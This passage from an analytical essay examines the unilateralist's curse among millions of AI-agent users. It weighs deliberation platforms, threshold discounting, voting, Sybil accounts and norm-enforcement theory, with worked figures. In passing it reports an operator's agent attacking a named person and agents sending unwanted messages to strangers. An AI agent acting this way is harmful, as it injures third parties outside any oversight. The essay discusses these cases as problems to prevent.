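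This adjustment probably has limits. If each member of a group of 1,000 agreed with a proposal 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all of them would agree only 37 per cent of the time, and a group of a million would almost never agree. The students were dividing money among themselves rather than judging what was good for everyone, so the figures are weak evidence of how often well-meaning people would agree. None of them could take the money without the group's approval. A failed vote delayed the outcome, whereas in a unilateralist situation it may lead the most optimistic member to act alone.

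### Deliberation among thousands

Software can now make it easier for large groups to exchange views. On the online platform Polis, for example, participants write short statements and vote to agree with, disagree with or pass on the statements of others. The platform groups people who vote alike and shows which statements the groups agree on. Participants do not need to read every statement or talk to one another directly.

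Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a language model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries, 275 statements remained.

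Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with it, multiplied the two probabilities, and kept the statement if the result was above about 0.72. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group but only 40 per cent of the smaller group would score 0.4 and fail, although nearly four-fifths of all participants agreed with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection by giving a dissenting group something close to a veto, but it does not protect dissenters who do not form a group of their own.

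Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's existing ones. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics. These tests did not measure whether the participants had learned anything or whether the exercise had improved their judgement. Polis collects opinions about statements, and people can vote on all of them without giving or hearing a reason.

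The Habermas Machine comes closer to a discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each participant privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose the best drafts. Participants then ranked those drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

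Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, though the human mediators were other participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. The more relevant result is that groups moved towards agreement after mediation. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so that a group divided four to one scores 60 points. This gap widened by about eight points on average after mediation. In one set of groups, the proportion in which all five members were on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

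Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their level of agreement did not change, so exchanging opinions was not enough to produce a common view, at least on political questions in a session of about an hour. Mediation helped, but in more than 60 per cent of the groups at least one person still did not share the others' position. That is a good result for a political discussion but a poor one for a group in which any single member can act.

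The study also measured agreement rather than accuracy, since questions about the voting age have no answer that the researchers could check. In one trial, a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population met for three one-hour sessions. Opinions shifted in the same direction across separate groups on five of nine questions, but not on Brexit. The assembly did not include the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead the system to produce an ill-informed statement.

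A statement that everyone endorses is also different from a common estimate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that common ground may consist of points that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without firmly believing them, or even of an agreed list of disagreements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, did not regard consensus as the goal of deliberation. Actors in a unilateralist situation need to settle whether to act, but they could do that by adopting a decision rule while continuing to disagree.

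Nobody has tested the Habermas Machine in groups larger than five. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for all ten clusters together. Participants could inspect the statement at each level, making it easier to notice if the machine had invented an opinion. Under this plan, a million people would need six levels. Tessler and colleagues warn that larger groups may get short, bland statements, and that participants could misstate their views to influence the result.

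*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with software, people must read, write and return as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how many can take part. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This might suit people who already run agents, since they could send one to a discussion they had no time to attend. But they would still have to choose to send it, and then to act on what it reported.

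### People who did not take part

All these exercises suggest that a sample can deliberate and everyone else can benefit from its judgement. But the most optimistic person outside the sample remains uninformed and unrestrained, and can still decide the outcome.

How well the sample would judge depends on why its members make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people, drawn at random from a million users, pool their estimates of an initiative of value −1. If their errors are independent, the average has an error of only about 0.03, and they will almost certainly reject the initiative. If 90 per cent of the variance in their errors is shared, pooling cannot remove the shared part, and the sample wrongly approves the initiative about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a lone decider. Adding participants who have read the same news or consulted the same AI model therefore helps little,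 but an expert with new information could help a great deal.

Suppose the sample correctly rejects an initiative of value −3. About 1,350 in a million naive actors would launch it, and the sample contains one or two of them on average. If the discussion affects only those who attend, about 1,349 people remain ready to act. Tessler and colleagues note a similar limit in deliberative polls, in which a representative sample receives balanced information and discusses an issue before answering questions about it. Only the participants get the educational benefits.

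Publishing the verdict would change this for anyone who saw it. Suppose each reader gave the sample's estimate the same weight as their own. A reader would then favour the initiative only if their own error exceeded +6, and the chance of this happening to even one of a million readers is about one in 1,000. A published verdict can therefore prevent very harmful actions even if readers don't defer to it completely. It would be less effective against milder ones. At a value of −1, nearly 23,000 of the million would still go ahead, compared with about 159,000 without the verdict.

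The difficulty is reaching enough people. If the verdict reached 90 per cent of the million users, about 135 of the remaining 100,000 would be expected to launch the initiative of value −3. The verdict would have to reach all but about 510 users to reduce the chance of any launch to one half. The people it missed might also be more optimistic than average, because someone who has already decided that an idea is good has little reason to look for advice. The objection is therefore too strong as a claim about each non-participant, since any one of them could learn of the verdict, but it holds for a large group in which some people always miss the message.

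Deliberation can also affect people who have never heard of it. In the early 2000s, patients and doctors in the United States complained that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. A public consultation led to a new algorithm that weighs ten factors and applied to patients whether or not they had taken part. Tessler and colleagues cite this as a success with one serious limitation, which was that it took 20 years. The participants did not need to persuade every patient, because the result took effect through the allocation system.

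Collective Constitutional AI has a similar structure. Its 1,002 participants made no promises about their own behaviour, but their principles shaped a model that would respond the same way to people who had never voted. Such a model could restrain an uninformed user, but the participants chose general principles for a chatbot and did not judge any particular initiative. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed those principles, and they removed proposals that training could not carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. A user who disliked the result could also switch to another company's model, which OpenClaw already lets people do.

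## Discounting one's own judgement without talking to anyone

Someone who has joined no discussion and seen no published verdict can still consider what other people in the same position probably believe. This remedy, called epistemic deference, seems the best suited to a crowd of strangers. If it works, at least one remedy for the unilateralist's curse requires neither a small group nor a list of its members.

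### Agreement among rational people

Bostrom and colleagues start from a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns people who use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and who start with the same prior, the probability each assigns before seeing any private evidence. Aumann proved that their posteriors, the probabilities they hold after seeing that evidence, must be identical if those posteriors and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

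Suppose two people think an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and each then receives a private clue that is right 75 per cent of the time. One receives a favourable clue and raises their probability that the initiative is good to 75 per cent. The other receives an unfavourable clue and lowers theirs to 25 per cent. When they announce these figures, each can work out which clue the other received. The clues cancel out, so both return to 50 per cent without explaining their reasoning.

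If everyone made the same estimate, the curse would disappear. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people start from identical priors, and they point out that making everyone's honest posterior common knowledge is difficult for the same reasons that sharing data is. Aumann's theorem gives people a reason to take strangers' opinions seriously, but they still need some way to learn those opinions, just as the two people in the example had to hear each other's figures.

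### Shading a bid

Auctions offer a method that doesn't require hearing from anyone else. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed that oil companies had earned poor returns year after year on offshore leases bought from the United States government. Kagel (2003) explains their reasoning in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. Each company bid based on its own estimate of a tract's value. The estimates were right on average, but a company won only when its estimate was the highest or nearly so, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

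The overshoot grows with the number of bidders. Suppose each bidder's estimate is off by a random amount between minus $12 and plus $12, with every amount equally likely. The highest of four estimates is then $7.20 too high on average, and the highest of seven is $9 too high. A careful bidder therefore assumes their estimate is the highest, subtracts the expected overshoot, and bids no more than the remainder, which economists call bid shading. This requires knowing how many rivals there are, but not who they are.

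Assuming that one's own estimate is the highest does no harm when it is false, because someone with a higher estimate wins the auction anyway. The same holds in a unilateralist situation, where a person's choice changes the outcome only if nobody else acts. Each member should therefore judge the initiative as if their estimate were the most favourable in the group.

This argument assumes that one act is enough to produce the whole outcome, as when someone publishes a secret. If each act does its own damage, as when many users' agents each send unwanted messages, a person's choice matters whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to assume that their own estimate is the highest. A crowd makes more mistakes in total than one person does, but each member is no more likely to make one, so the size of the crowd is not a reason for members to discount their own judgement.

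### The best threshold

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the discount should be. They assume that the true values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that people's errors do too. Everyone acts only if their estimate exceeds the same threshold T. The chance that nobody acts is F(T − V\*)^N, so the best T is the one that maximises the expected value of

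V\* × (1 − F(T − V\*)^N).

The best threshold, T, is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. A person whose estimate is exactly T is indifferent between acting and not acting, because the initiative's expected value is zero if everyone else's estimate is assumed to be lower.

These thresholds are close to the average of the group's highest error, which is 0.56 for two people and 1.03 for four. Someone with no prior view of the initiative's value should subtract exactly that average from their estimate. The prior that Bostrom and colleagues use, which makes very good initiatives rare, changes the answer only slightly. Among a million people, the highest error averages 4.86 and the best threshold is about 4.9. If people's estimates of a project's net benefit are typically off by £10 million, each person in the million should go ahead only if the benefit looks greater than about £49 million.

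The table gives the results when everyone uses the average highest error as the threshold.

| People able to act | Threshold | Chance that an initiative of value −1 goes ahead | Chance that an initiative of value +1 does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 4 | 1.03 | 8 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.1 per cent | practically zero |
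| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.2 per cent | practically zero |

A million naive actors would be certain to launch the harmful initiative, but a million people who all apply the threshold almost never launch it. On these assumptions, they also decide far better than one person would, because the highest of many normally distributed errors is fairly predictable. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 among four people but only about 0.25 among a million, so subtracting its average leaves little error.

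### What each person has to know

The table assumes that everyone knows the size of the group. If a million people all believe there are only 1,000 of them, they use a threshold of 3.24 when the right one is 4.86. An initiative of value about −1.6 then goes ahead half the time, and one of value −1 is almost certain to go ahead, because about 11 people favour it strongly enough to act. If 1,000 people believe they are a million, they are too cautious and miss an initiative of value +1.6 slightly more than half the time.

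A rough count is still useful, because at this scale a tenfold error in the headcount moves the threshold by only about 0.5. If everyone raises their threshold, the even-odds value rises by the same amount. If all million people used a threshold of 3, chosen without any calculation, the even-odds value would improve from −4.83 to −1.83.

People's guesses about the size of the group will differ, however, and those who think it is smallest will set the lowest thresholds, which brings back a version of the curse. Suppose 990,000 members of the million use the right threshold, while the other 10,000 believe that only ten people could act and use a threshold of 1.54. There is then an even chance that at least one of those 10,000 will launch an initiative of value −2.3. Nearly everyone has to apply a sensible threshold, because a few naive actors can launch a harmful initiative even when everyone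 else holds back.

The right threshold also depends on how much people's errors overlap. If 90 per cent of the variance is common to everyone, the highest error in a million averages about 1.5 instead of the 4.9 expected if errors were independent. People who kept a threshold of 4.9 would be much too cautious, and would launch an initiative of value +3 little more than a third of the time. With the correct threshold of 1.5, they would launch an initiative of value −1 about 15 per cent of the time, hardly better than a lone decider. No member of a crowd can observe the overlap directly, and someone who never talks to the others has little evidence about it.

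Other people's restraint is evidence that an initiative is bad only if they judge it by a similar standard. Someone who cares mainly about open access to information learns little from the restraint of people who care mainly about privacy. If only 1,000 of a million potential actors shared this person's standard, the best estimate of the initiative's value by that standard would call for a threshold near 3.2. Discounting for error does not account for objections from the rest of the million, however strong.

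The calculation also starts from a shared prior. With new technology, people often cannot say whether a good outcome is 10 per cent or 60 per cent likely, a problem economists call ambiguity. *Unanimity under Ambiguity* (Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues, 2024) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict, and finds that ambiguous priors may drastically undermine earlier theoretical results about the quality of jury decisions. These juries resemble groups facing the curse because any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one member of such a group can act.

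### Signals that are only good or bad

The LessWrong post that defends rational unilateralists uses a different model, in which large groups do much worse. An initiative is equally likely to be good or bad, and launching a bad one is as harmful as missing a good one. Each person receives a private signal, "good" or "bad", that is right 75 per cent of the time. Everyone knows these facts, but nobody can communicate.

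The post's argument against naive action implies that a person with a good signal should hold back if everyone else follows their own signals. But if everyone holds back whatever their signals, their silence reveals nothing about those signals, so a person with a good signal should act on it after all. If everyone reasons this way, they all follow their signals again, and the original reason to hold back returns.

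The way out is to randomise. In the post's equilibrium, people with bad signals hold back, and people with good signals act with some probability x. The right x makes a person with a good signal indifferent between acting and holding back. A good signal favours the initiative by three to one, so the silence of the others must count against it by three to one. For 15 people this requires

(1 − 0.25x)^14 = 3 × (1 − 0.75x)^14,

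where the left side is the chance that the other 14 all hold back if the initiative is bad, and the right side is three times the chance that they do so if it is good. The solution is about 0.15. Each person with a good signal should therefore act about 15 per cent of the time.

For a million people, x is about 2.2 in a million. On average, 0.55 people then act if the initiative is bad and 1.65 if it is good. A bad initiative goes ahead about 42 per cent of the time, and a good one fails to go ahead about 19 per cent of the time. Since the two cases are equally likely, the group is wrong about 31 per cent of the time. One person following a signal would be wrong 25 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to let a single member decide, chosen by an arbitrary rule such as height.

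Randomising still beats naive action, because a million naive actors would launch every initiative and be wrong half the time. More accurate signals reduce the problem but do not remove it. With signals that are 99 per cent accurate, a very large group that randomises is wrong about 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for one person.

### Why the models disagree

The post borrows its mathematics from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a paper on juries that must be unanimous to convict. Because one juror can acquit alone, a vote to acquit corresponds to launching an initiative, and an innocent defendant corresponds to a good initiative. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that jurors who reason strategically may be highly likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with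 the size of the jury.

*A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) replaces the two possible signals with a continuous range. Each juror votes to convict if the signal of guilt is stronger than some cut-off, much as a group member uses an action threshold. Jurors no longer have to randomise, a behaviour Duggan and Martinelli regard as an undesirable artefact of having only two signals.

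They also proved that a large unanimous jury keeps making mistakes at a rate above zero if no juror can ever be arbitrarily sure of guilt or of innocence. The result holds under somewhat broader conditions too. In one of their examples, evidence of guilt can be arbitrarily strong but evidence of innocence cannot exceed a fixed strength, and the jury's error rates are the same at any size. If evidence of innocence never exceeds three to one, and the two kinds of mistake matter equally, their formulas give a 19 per cent chance of convicting an innocent defendant and a 42 per cent chance of acquitting a guilty one. These figures match those for the million people with two signals. The group's performance depends on how strong the evidence can be for the step that one person can take alone.

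In a revised version of their 1999 paper, Duggan and Martinelli add that the chance of a mistake may fall to zero without their condition. Meirowitz (2002), in *Informative voting and condorcet jury theorems with a continuum of types*, found that it does fall to zero in a model where some signals are perfectly or almost perfectly informative. In his model, a large enough group always does better than one person deciding alone, even if the group's decision must be unanimous.

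Normally distributed errors produce such signals. If an initiative is worth either +1 or −1, an estimate of 4.86 is nearly 17,000 times as likely when it is worth +1 as when it is worth −1. In a group of a million, at least one person almost always receives evidence that strong if the initiative is good, and almost never does if it is bad. The threshold can therefore separate the two cases very reliably.

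If errors follow a double-exponential distribution, which makes very large errors more common than a normal distribution does, even a very high estimate is never more than about 17 times as likely when the initiative is worth +1 as when it is worth −1. Even with the best threshold, a very large group is wrong about 11 per cent of the time, however large it grows, compared with 12 per cent for one person. If a million people with such errors used the threshold meant for normal errors, initiatives of value −4.7 would go ahead half the time. A million naive actors with normal errors would do only slightly worse.

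Extremely high estimates therefore matter a great deal, and their meaning differs between the models. Under normal errors they reliably indicate a good initiative, but among real people they may more often indicate a misunderstanding. A user who is sure that an unsupervised agent will greatly help strangers has probably not seen evidence of 17,000 to one in its favour. This makes the pessimistic results more realistic for AI agents. They imply that a crowd of careful people who never communicate might decide about as well as one person, which is much better than naive people would do but well short of the near-perfect results in the table.

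### Whether people discount enough

Laboratory auctions can test whether people allow for the number of other bidders. In the first such experiment, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) asked business students at Boston University to bid for the value of jars of coins and paper clips. Kagel reports that each jar was worth $8 and that the students' estimates averaged $5.13, so a typical student was in no danger of overpaying. Yet the average winning bid was $10.01. The number of bidders ranged from 4 to 26 and had no significant effect on what individuals bid, although careful bidders would have allowed for it. A few grossly inflated bids strongly affected the average winning bid, but this is less of a flaw here than in most experiments, because the most extreme individual also decides the outcome in a unilateralist situation.

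The students had no chance to learn, but the bidders in Kagel and Levin's (1986) *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* did. They had all taken part in at least one earlier experiment of this kind, and they saw the outcome of each auction and kept their profits. In groups of three or four, they earned an average of $4.32 per auction, compared with the $7.48 that theory predicts for fully rational bidders. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost an average of $0.54, compared with a predicted profit of $4.82.

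These bidders raised their individual bids when they faced more rivals. Having to outbid more people is some reason to bid higher, but rational bidders in this experiment would have bid less, because the growing risk of overestimating the value outweighed the extra competition. Unilateralist situations usually lack this competitive pressure, because someone acting for the common good gains nothing by being the one who acts. The auctions may therefore exaggerate how badly people would adjust in unilateralist situations.

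Later studies found similar overbidding. Inexperienced bidders in 11 experimental series lost $2.57 on average in their first nine auctions, and about 41 per cent eventually went bankrupt. In *The Winner's Curse*, Lind and Plott replicated and extended the early experiments with buyers and with sellers, and Kagel cites their work as evidence that the effect is robust. Professional bidders from the construction industry made the same mistake in the laboratory.

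Companies may do better when their own money is at stake, but the evidence is mixed. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) found that companies lost money on average on early offshore oil leases that attracted seven or more bidders. Kagel reports that the researchers preferred an explanation other than carelessness: most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so companies may have discounted correctly for the number of rivals they expected and then met more. This is the same mistake as using the threshold for 1,000 in a group of a million, and it may have cost experienced firms money in groups of fewer than ten. A 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, which the LessWrong post cites, found that companies bid much as rational bidders would.

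Experiments with juries give more encouraging results. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put people into groups of three or six and gave each person a private clue about which of two states, standing for guilt and innocence, was true. When conviction required unanimity, many participants voted to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence. They chose not to use their power to acquit alone, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Group decisions fitted the theory less well than individual votes did.

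People can therefore discount their own information when the rules are simple and the group is small enough to picture. But in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, which are closer to real unilateralist situations, people still acted too often overall. No group in these auction and jury experiments had more than 26 members, and bidders who had adjusted fairly well in groups of three or four failed in groups of six or seven. Kagel concludes that people learn how to behave in a particular setting without learning a general principle they can apply elsewhere. Bidders who had learned to adjust for a few rivals would have little idea how to adjust for a million.

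The bidders also had feedback that most agent users lack. Those who overbid lost their own money, and those who went bankrupt had to leave the experiment, so the remaining bidders were more careful than the original group. When an agent harms a stranger, its operator may lose nothing and never hear about it. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did hear about the attack, but left the agent running for six more days.

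## Votes and conformity norms

Someone who cannot work out how far to discount an estimate can still practise moral deference by following a rule about who decides. This takes much less calculation than setting an action threshold, but more self-control, because deferring, unlike discounting, leaves a person still wanting to act.

Bostrom and colleagues give a reason a convinced person might comply. According to one form of rule consequentialism, a moral theory, an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Most people cannot correct their own beliefs as precisely as the threshold method requires, so those rules would plausibly include a norm of deference. Followers of other moral theories could adopt the same norm as a practical guide. But the argument depends on general acceptance, so someone who expects many others to ignore the norm has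 less reason to follow it.

### The tallest person decides

Under the tallest-person rule, one person decides for the whole group, so an initiative of value −1 goes ahead 16 per cent of the time whether the group has five members or a million. The rule does not protect against that person's errors.

If only the tallest member may act, each member has to know whether anyone taller could also act. Five colleagues can see this at a glance, but a million strangers cannot. If everyone assumes that someone taller exists, nobody acts, even on a good initiative. Anyone who wrongly assumes that they are the tallest will act when they should not.

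A crowd could imitate the rule with a private lottery, in which each of a million people takes a one-in-a-million chance of getting to decide. This requires only a rough headcount and no contact between people, but the number of winners varies, and about 37 per cent of the time nobody wins. An initiative of value −1 goes ahead about 15 per cent of the time, and one of value +1 does not go ahead 43 per cent of the time. The larger problem is that nobody can check the draw, so a person who badly wants to act can draw again.

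### More voters, better verdicts, less obedience

The second rule is to press for a majority vote among those able to act, obey the result, and encourage others to do the same. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one very optimistic member has no more influence than any other. Five people voting on an initiative of value −1 wrongly approve it about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for five naive actors.

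The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters' errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

But a vote does not take away anyone's power to act alone. Suppose an initiative is harmful, each voter has a 55 per cent chance of recognising this, and one voter in 100 would ignore the result and follow their own judgement. The table gives the chance that the majority is right and the chance that nobody in the group both favours the initiative and would defy the vote.

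| Voters | Majority is right | Nobody would defy the vote and act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 101 | 84 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1,001 | 99.9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1,000,001 | practically 100 per cent | practically zero |

A group of five almost always obeys its vote but often reaches the wrong verdict. Enlarging the group to a million corrects the verdict but makes it almost certain that someone will disobey. About 450,000 of the million lose the vote, and for an even chance that none of them acts, no more than about one in 650,000 could be willing to defy the result.

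The requirement is looser for very harmful initiatives, because fewer people favour them. If the value is −3 and errors are independent and normally distributed, only about 1,350 people in a million are on the losing side. It is enough if all but one in 1,950 of them obey, though that is still a far higher rate of obedience than most laws achieve.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are more likely than not to be right and that they judge independently. If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. If most voters take their opinion from the same commentator, or the same AI model, a million votes may reflect only a handful of separate judgements.

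Who can vote can also bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an initiative only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing them. If only people able to act can vote, someone who removed AI agent software because they found it too dangerous would lose their vote. Suppose an initiative has a value of −0.5, and the half of the population with the more pessimistic errors never installs an agent. The whole population would reject the initiative by 69 per cent to 31, but the people able to act would approve it by 62 per cent to 38. Letting everyone the initiative affects vote would correct this, but also make the electorate larger and harder to list.

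### One person, many accounts

The organisers of a vote must be able to reach the voters, receive their answers and count each person once. OpenClaw's update notes could announce a vote but not collect the answers. An online forum could collect them, but it would count accounts rather than people.

Suppose 100,000 people vote honestly and reject an initiative by 55,000 to 45,000. One enthusiast with 10,001 extra accounts can reverse the result. On Moltbook, each owner had 88 registered agents on average, so a vote there with one ballot per agent would have mainly measured how much effort people put into registering agents. Condorcet's theorem does not help, because it assumes that voters err independently, and one person's 10,001 accounts all vote the same way.

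People can deliberate under pseudonyms because a good argument is equally good from any account. A vote gets its authority from the number of people behind it, so its organisers need to tell people apart, even if they don't need their names. They could do this by checking identity documents or payment cards. But people who refused the check would lose only their votes and keep their agents, so the vote would miss some of those most likely to act alone.

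Duplicate accounts also make it hard to punish anyone who defies the result. Wolitzky's survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), describes the problem of "cheap pseudonyms" in online markets. A trader with a bad reputation can usually leave and return under a new name, so no punishment can make an established member worse off than a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), whose work Wolitzky summarises, found that markets can partly solve this by putting newcomers at a disadvantage, for example through unfavourable terms in their first trades. A site for AI agents could similarly make new accounts wait before posting or voting. The wait would deter cheating by making it slower to start over, but it would also burden honest newcomers and have no effect on someone whose agent never uses the site.

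### Guessing what the majority thinks

Under the third rule, a member acts only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. A crowd could follow this rule without organising or knowing who its members are, but each member would still need to know what the others think.

If someone knows only their own estimate of an initiative's value and that estimate is positive, their best guess is that the initiative is good and that most other people will therefore think so too. If the estimate is negative, their best guess is that most others will disapprove. Someone who imagines a vote on this basis always expects to win it, and so behaves exactly like a naive actor. Setting an action threshold avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone else is less favourable.

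The imagined vote therefore helps only people who have some independent knowledge of what others think, such as from conversations, laws or surveys. Bostrom and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They hope the rule will do some good even when people guess poorly, but this depends on the most enthusiastic members realising that they are unusually optimistic.

A conformity norm helps less the more strongly people project their own views onto others. Suppose each person guesses the typical opinion correctly except for including half of their own error. Five people would then launch an initiative of value −1 about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for naive actors. Among a million people, the value at which someone is as likely as not to act would improve from −4.83 to about −2.4. If the guess included only a tenth of the error, that value would be about −0.5, which is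 nearly harmless.

These figures assume that everyone projects to the same degree. If 10,000 people in the million assume that everyone agrees with them, they act as 10,000 naive actors, and the even-odds value returns to at least −3.8 however accurate the others are. Publishing what most users think or do would help those who read it, since they would no longer have to guess.

### What makes people keep to a norm

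Each of these rules works only if almost everyone in a large group complies, so it matters why people follow a norm they would rather break.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources for generations, such as Swiss villages with common grazing land. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight design principles that the lasting arrangements shared. One is clear boundaries, which define who may use the resource and where it ends. Another is monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them. Users of AI agents have neither, because anyone can join them by downloading a program and outsiders usually cannot tell who owns an agent.

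The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied ranchers and landowners in Shasta County, California, who settled disputes over stray cattle mostly by neighbourly custom. In *Order without Law* (1991), he argued that such norms develop in close-knit groups, where people easily learn how others behave and most members have some power to reward or punish one another. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky likewise regard exclusion and punishment as powerful threats in small groups, where members can observe one another accurately.

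Two African studies that Wolitzky reviews suggest that norms hold in close-knit groups more because members can punish one another than because they share a background and think alike. In rural western Kenya, Miguel and Gugerty (2005) found that ethnically mixed areas raised less money for schools and had worse-maintained wells. School committees there also recorded fewer sanctions against parents who did not pay. In Kampala, Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) asked people to share money with a stranger. Participants gave considerably more to members of their own ethnic group than to others when the recipient could see who they were, but no more when the recipient could not. The researchers interpret this as fear of later punishment rather than greater affection. Identifiability may therefore explain some of the cooperation that an observer might credit to shared values.

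### Punishment by strangers

Economists have asked whether strangers can enforce a norm, and their standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the model, people in a large population meet at random, play one round and move on without learning each other's names.

Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that cooperation can survive even here. Under a contagion strategy, anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody, which turns their next partners into defectors, until cooperation collapses throughout the population. If people are patient enough, fear of setting off this collapse keeps them cooperating.

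The punishment has to be credible as well as severe. A player who has just met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse, and will start defecting only if cooperating with a defector brings a large enough loss. *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of course slides hosted by Northwestern University, notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. A single defection, even an accidental one, also ends all cooperation. Contagious punishment would be absurd as a norm for restraining AI agents, because it would respond to one owner's reckless agent by making a million agents reckless.

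Kandori found a more robust arrangement in which each person carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that the community updates by fixed rules. A group that uses labels can sustain any outcome from which everyone benefits. However, the labels must stay attached to people, which is impossible when anyone can easily take a new pseudonym.

Contagion also requires everyone to be rational, and a large group probably contains someone who isn't. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, worked out what follows. They make three main assumptions:

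- Each player's payoff depends only on his or her own action and on how many others take each action, not on who takes it.
- Some players are "bad apples" who always take the same action, and their number is uncertain enough that any particular number is about as likely as one more. This holds, for instance, if each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a bad apple and the group is large.
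- The bad apples' action is "pairwise dominant", which means that anyone who takes it does better than anyone who does not. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is an example.

Under these conditions, as the group grows, nearly everyone defects nearly all the time in every equilibrium. If rational players mostly cooperated, bad apples would get higher payoffs than them by defecting. A rational player could imitate a bad apple, and the population would look as if it had contained one more bad apple from the start. Since that number of bad apples was about as likely as the actual number, the imitation would hardly change how others behaved. Every rational player would therefore be tempted to switch, so the cooperation could not be stable.

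The theorem includes a formula that limits how much cooperation is possible. For example, players might get 14 points each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 18 and the partner gets 6. If each of a million people has a 1 per cent chance of being a bad apple, rational players can cooperate in this game at most about 1.6 per cent of the time. For twelve people with the same chance, the formula sets no limit.

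In earlier results of this kind, the problem was poor information. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014), for example, finds that when members of a large group receive only noisy signals about what others did, long-run play stays close to what would happen in a single round. Sugaya and Wolitzky reach their conclusion even if everybody sees every action and however patient the players are, so better monitoring alone would not sustain the norm.

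Identifying individuals would not be enough on its own either. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) later allowed players to treat individuals differently. Cooperation on a public good still fails in large groups if members can only reward contributors, but it becomes possible if they can fine those who do not contribute. The community must be able to push a defector's payoff below the average without hurting everyone else as much. Few online communities can fine strangers, although forums can ban accounts.

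These theorems are about selfish people, while the unilateralist's curse arises among people who want the best for everyone. Someone who defies a vote because they believe the initiative will help the world gains nothing personally, so defiance is not pairwise dominant and the theorem does not strictly apply. It fits agent users better, because an owner who gives an agent more freedom saves time and effort while other people bear most of the risk. In a unilateralist situation, a single defector can also do the damage without corrupting anyone else.

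### Experiments with larger groups

The theorem describes groups that grow without limit. In the laboratory, norms start to fail at much smaller sizes.

Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, gave 308 students the chance to bind themselves to cooperate, in groups of four, eight or twelve. Each round, every student had 10 points and could put them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 2.4 and divided equally. A student always earned more by keeping the points, but if everyone contributed all their points, each earned 24, compared with 10 if nobody contributed.

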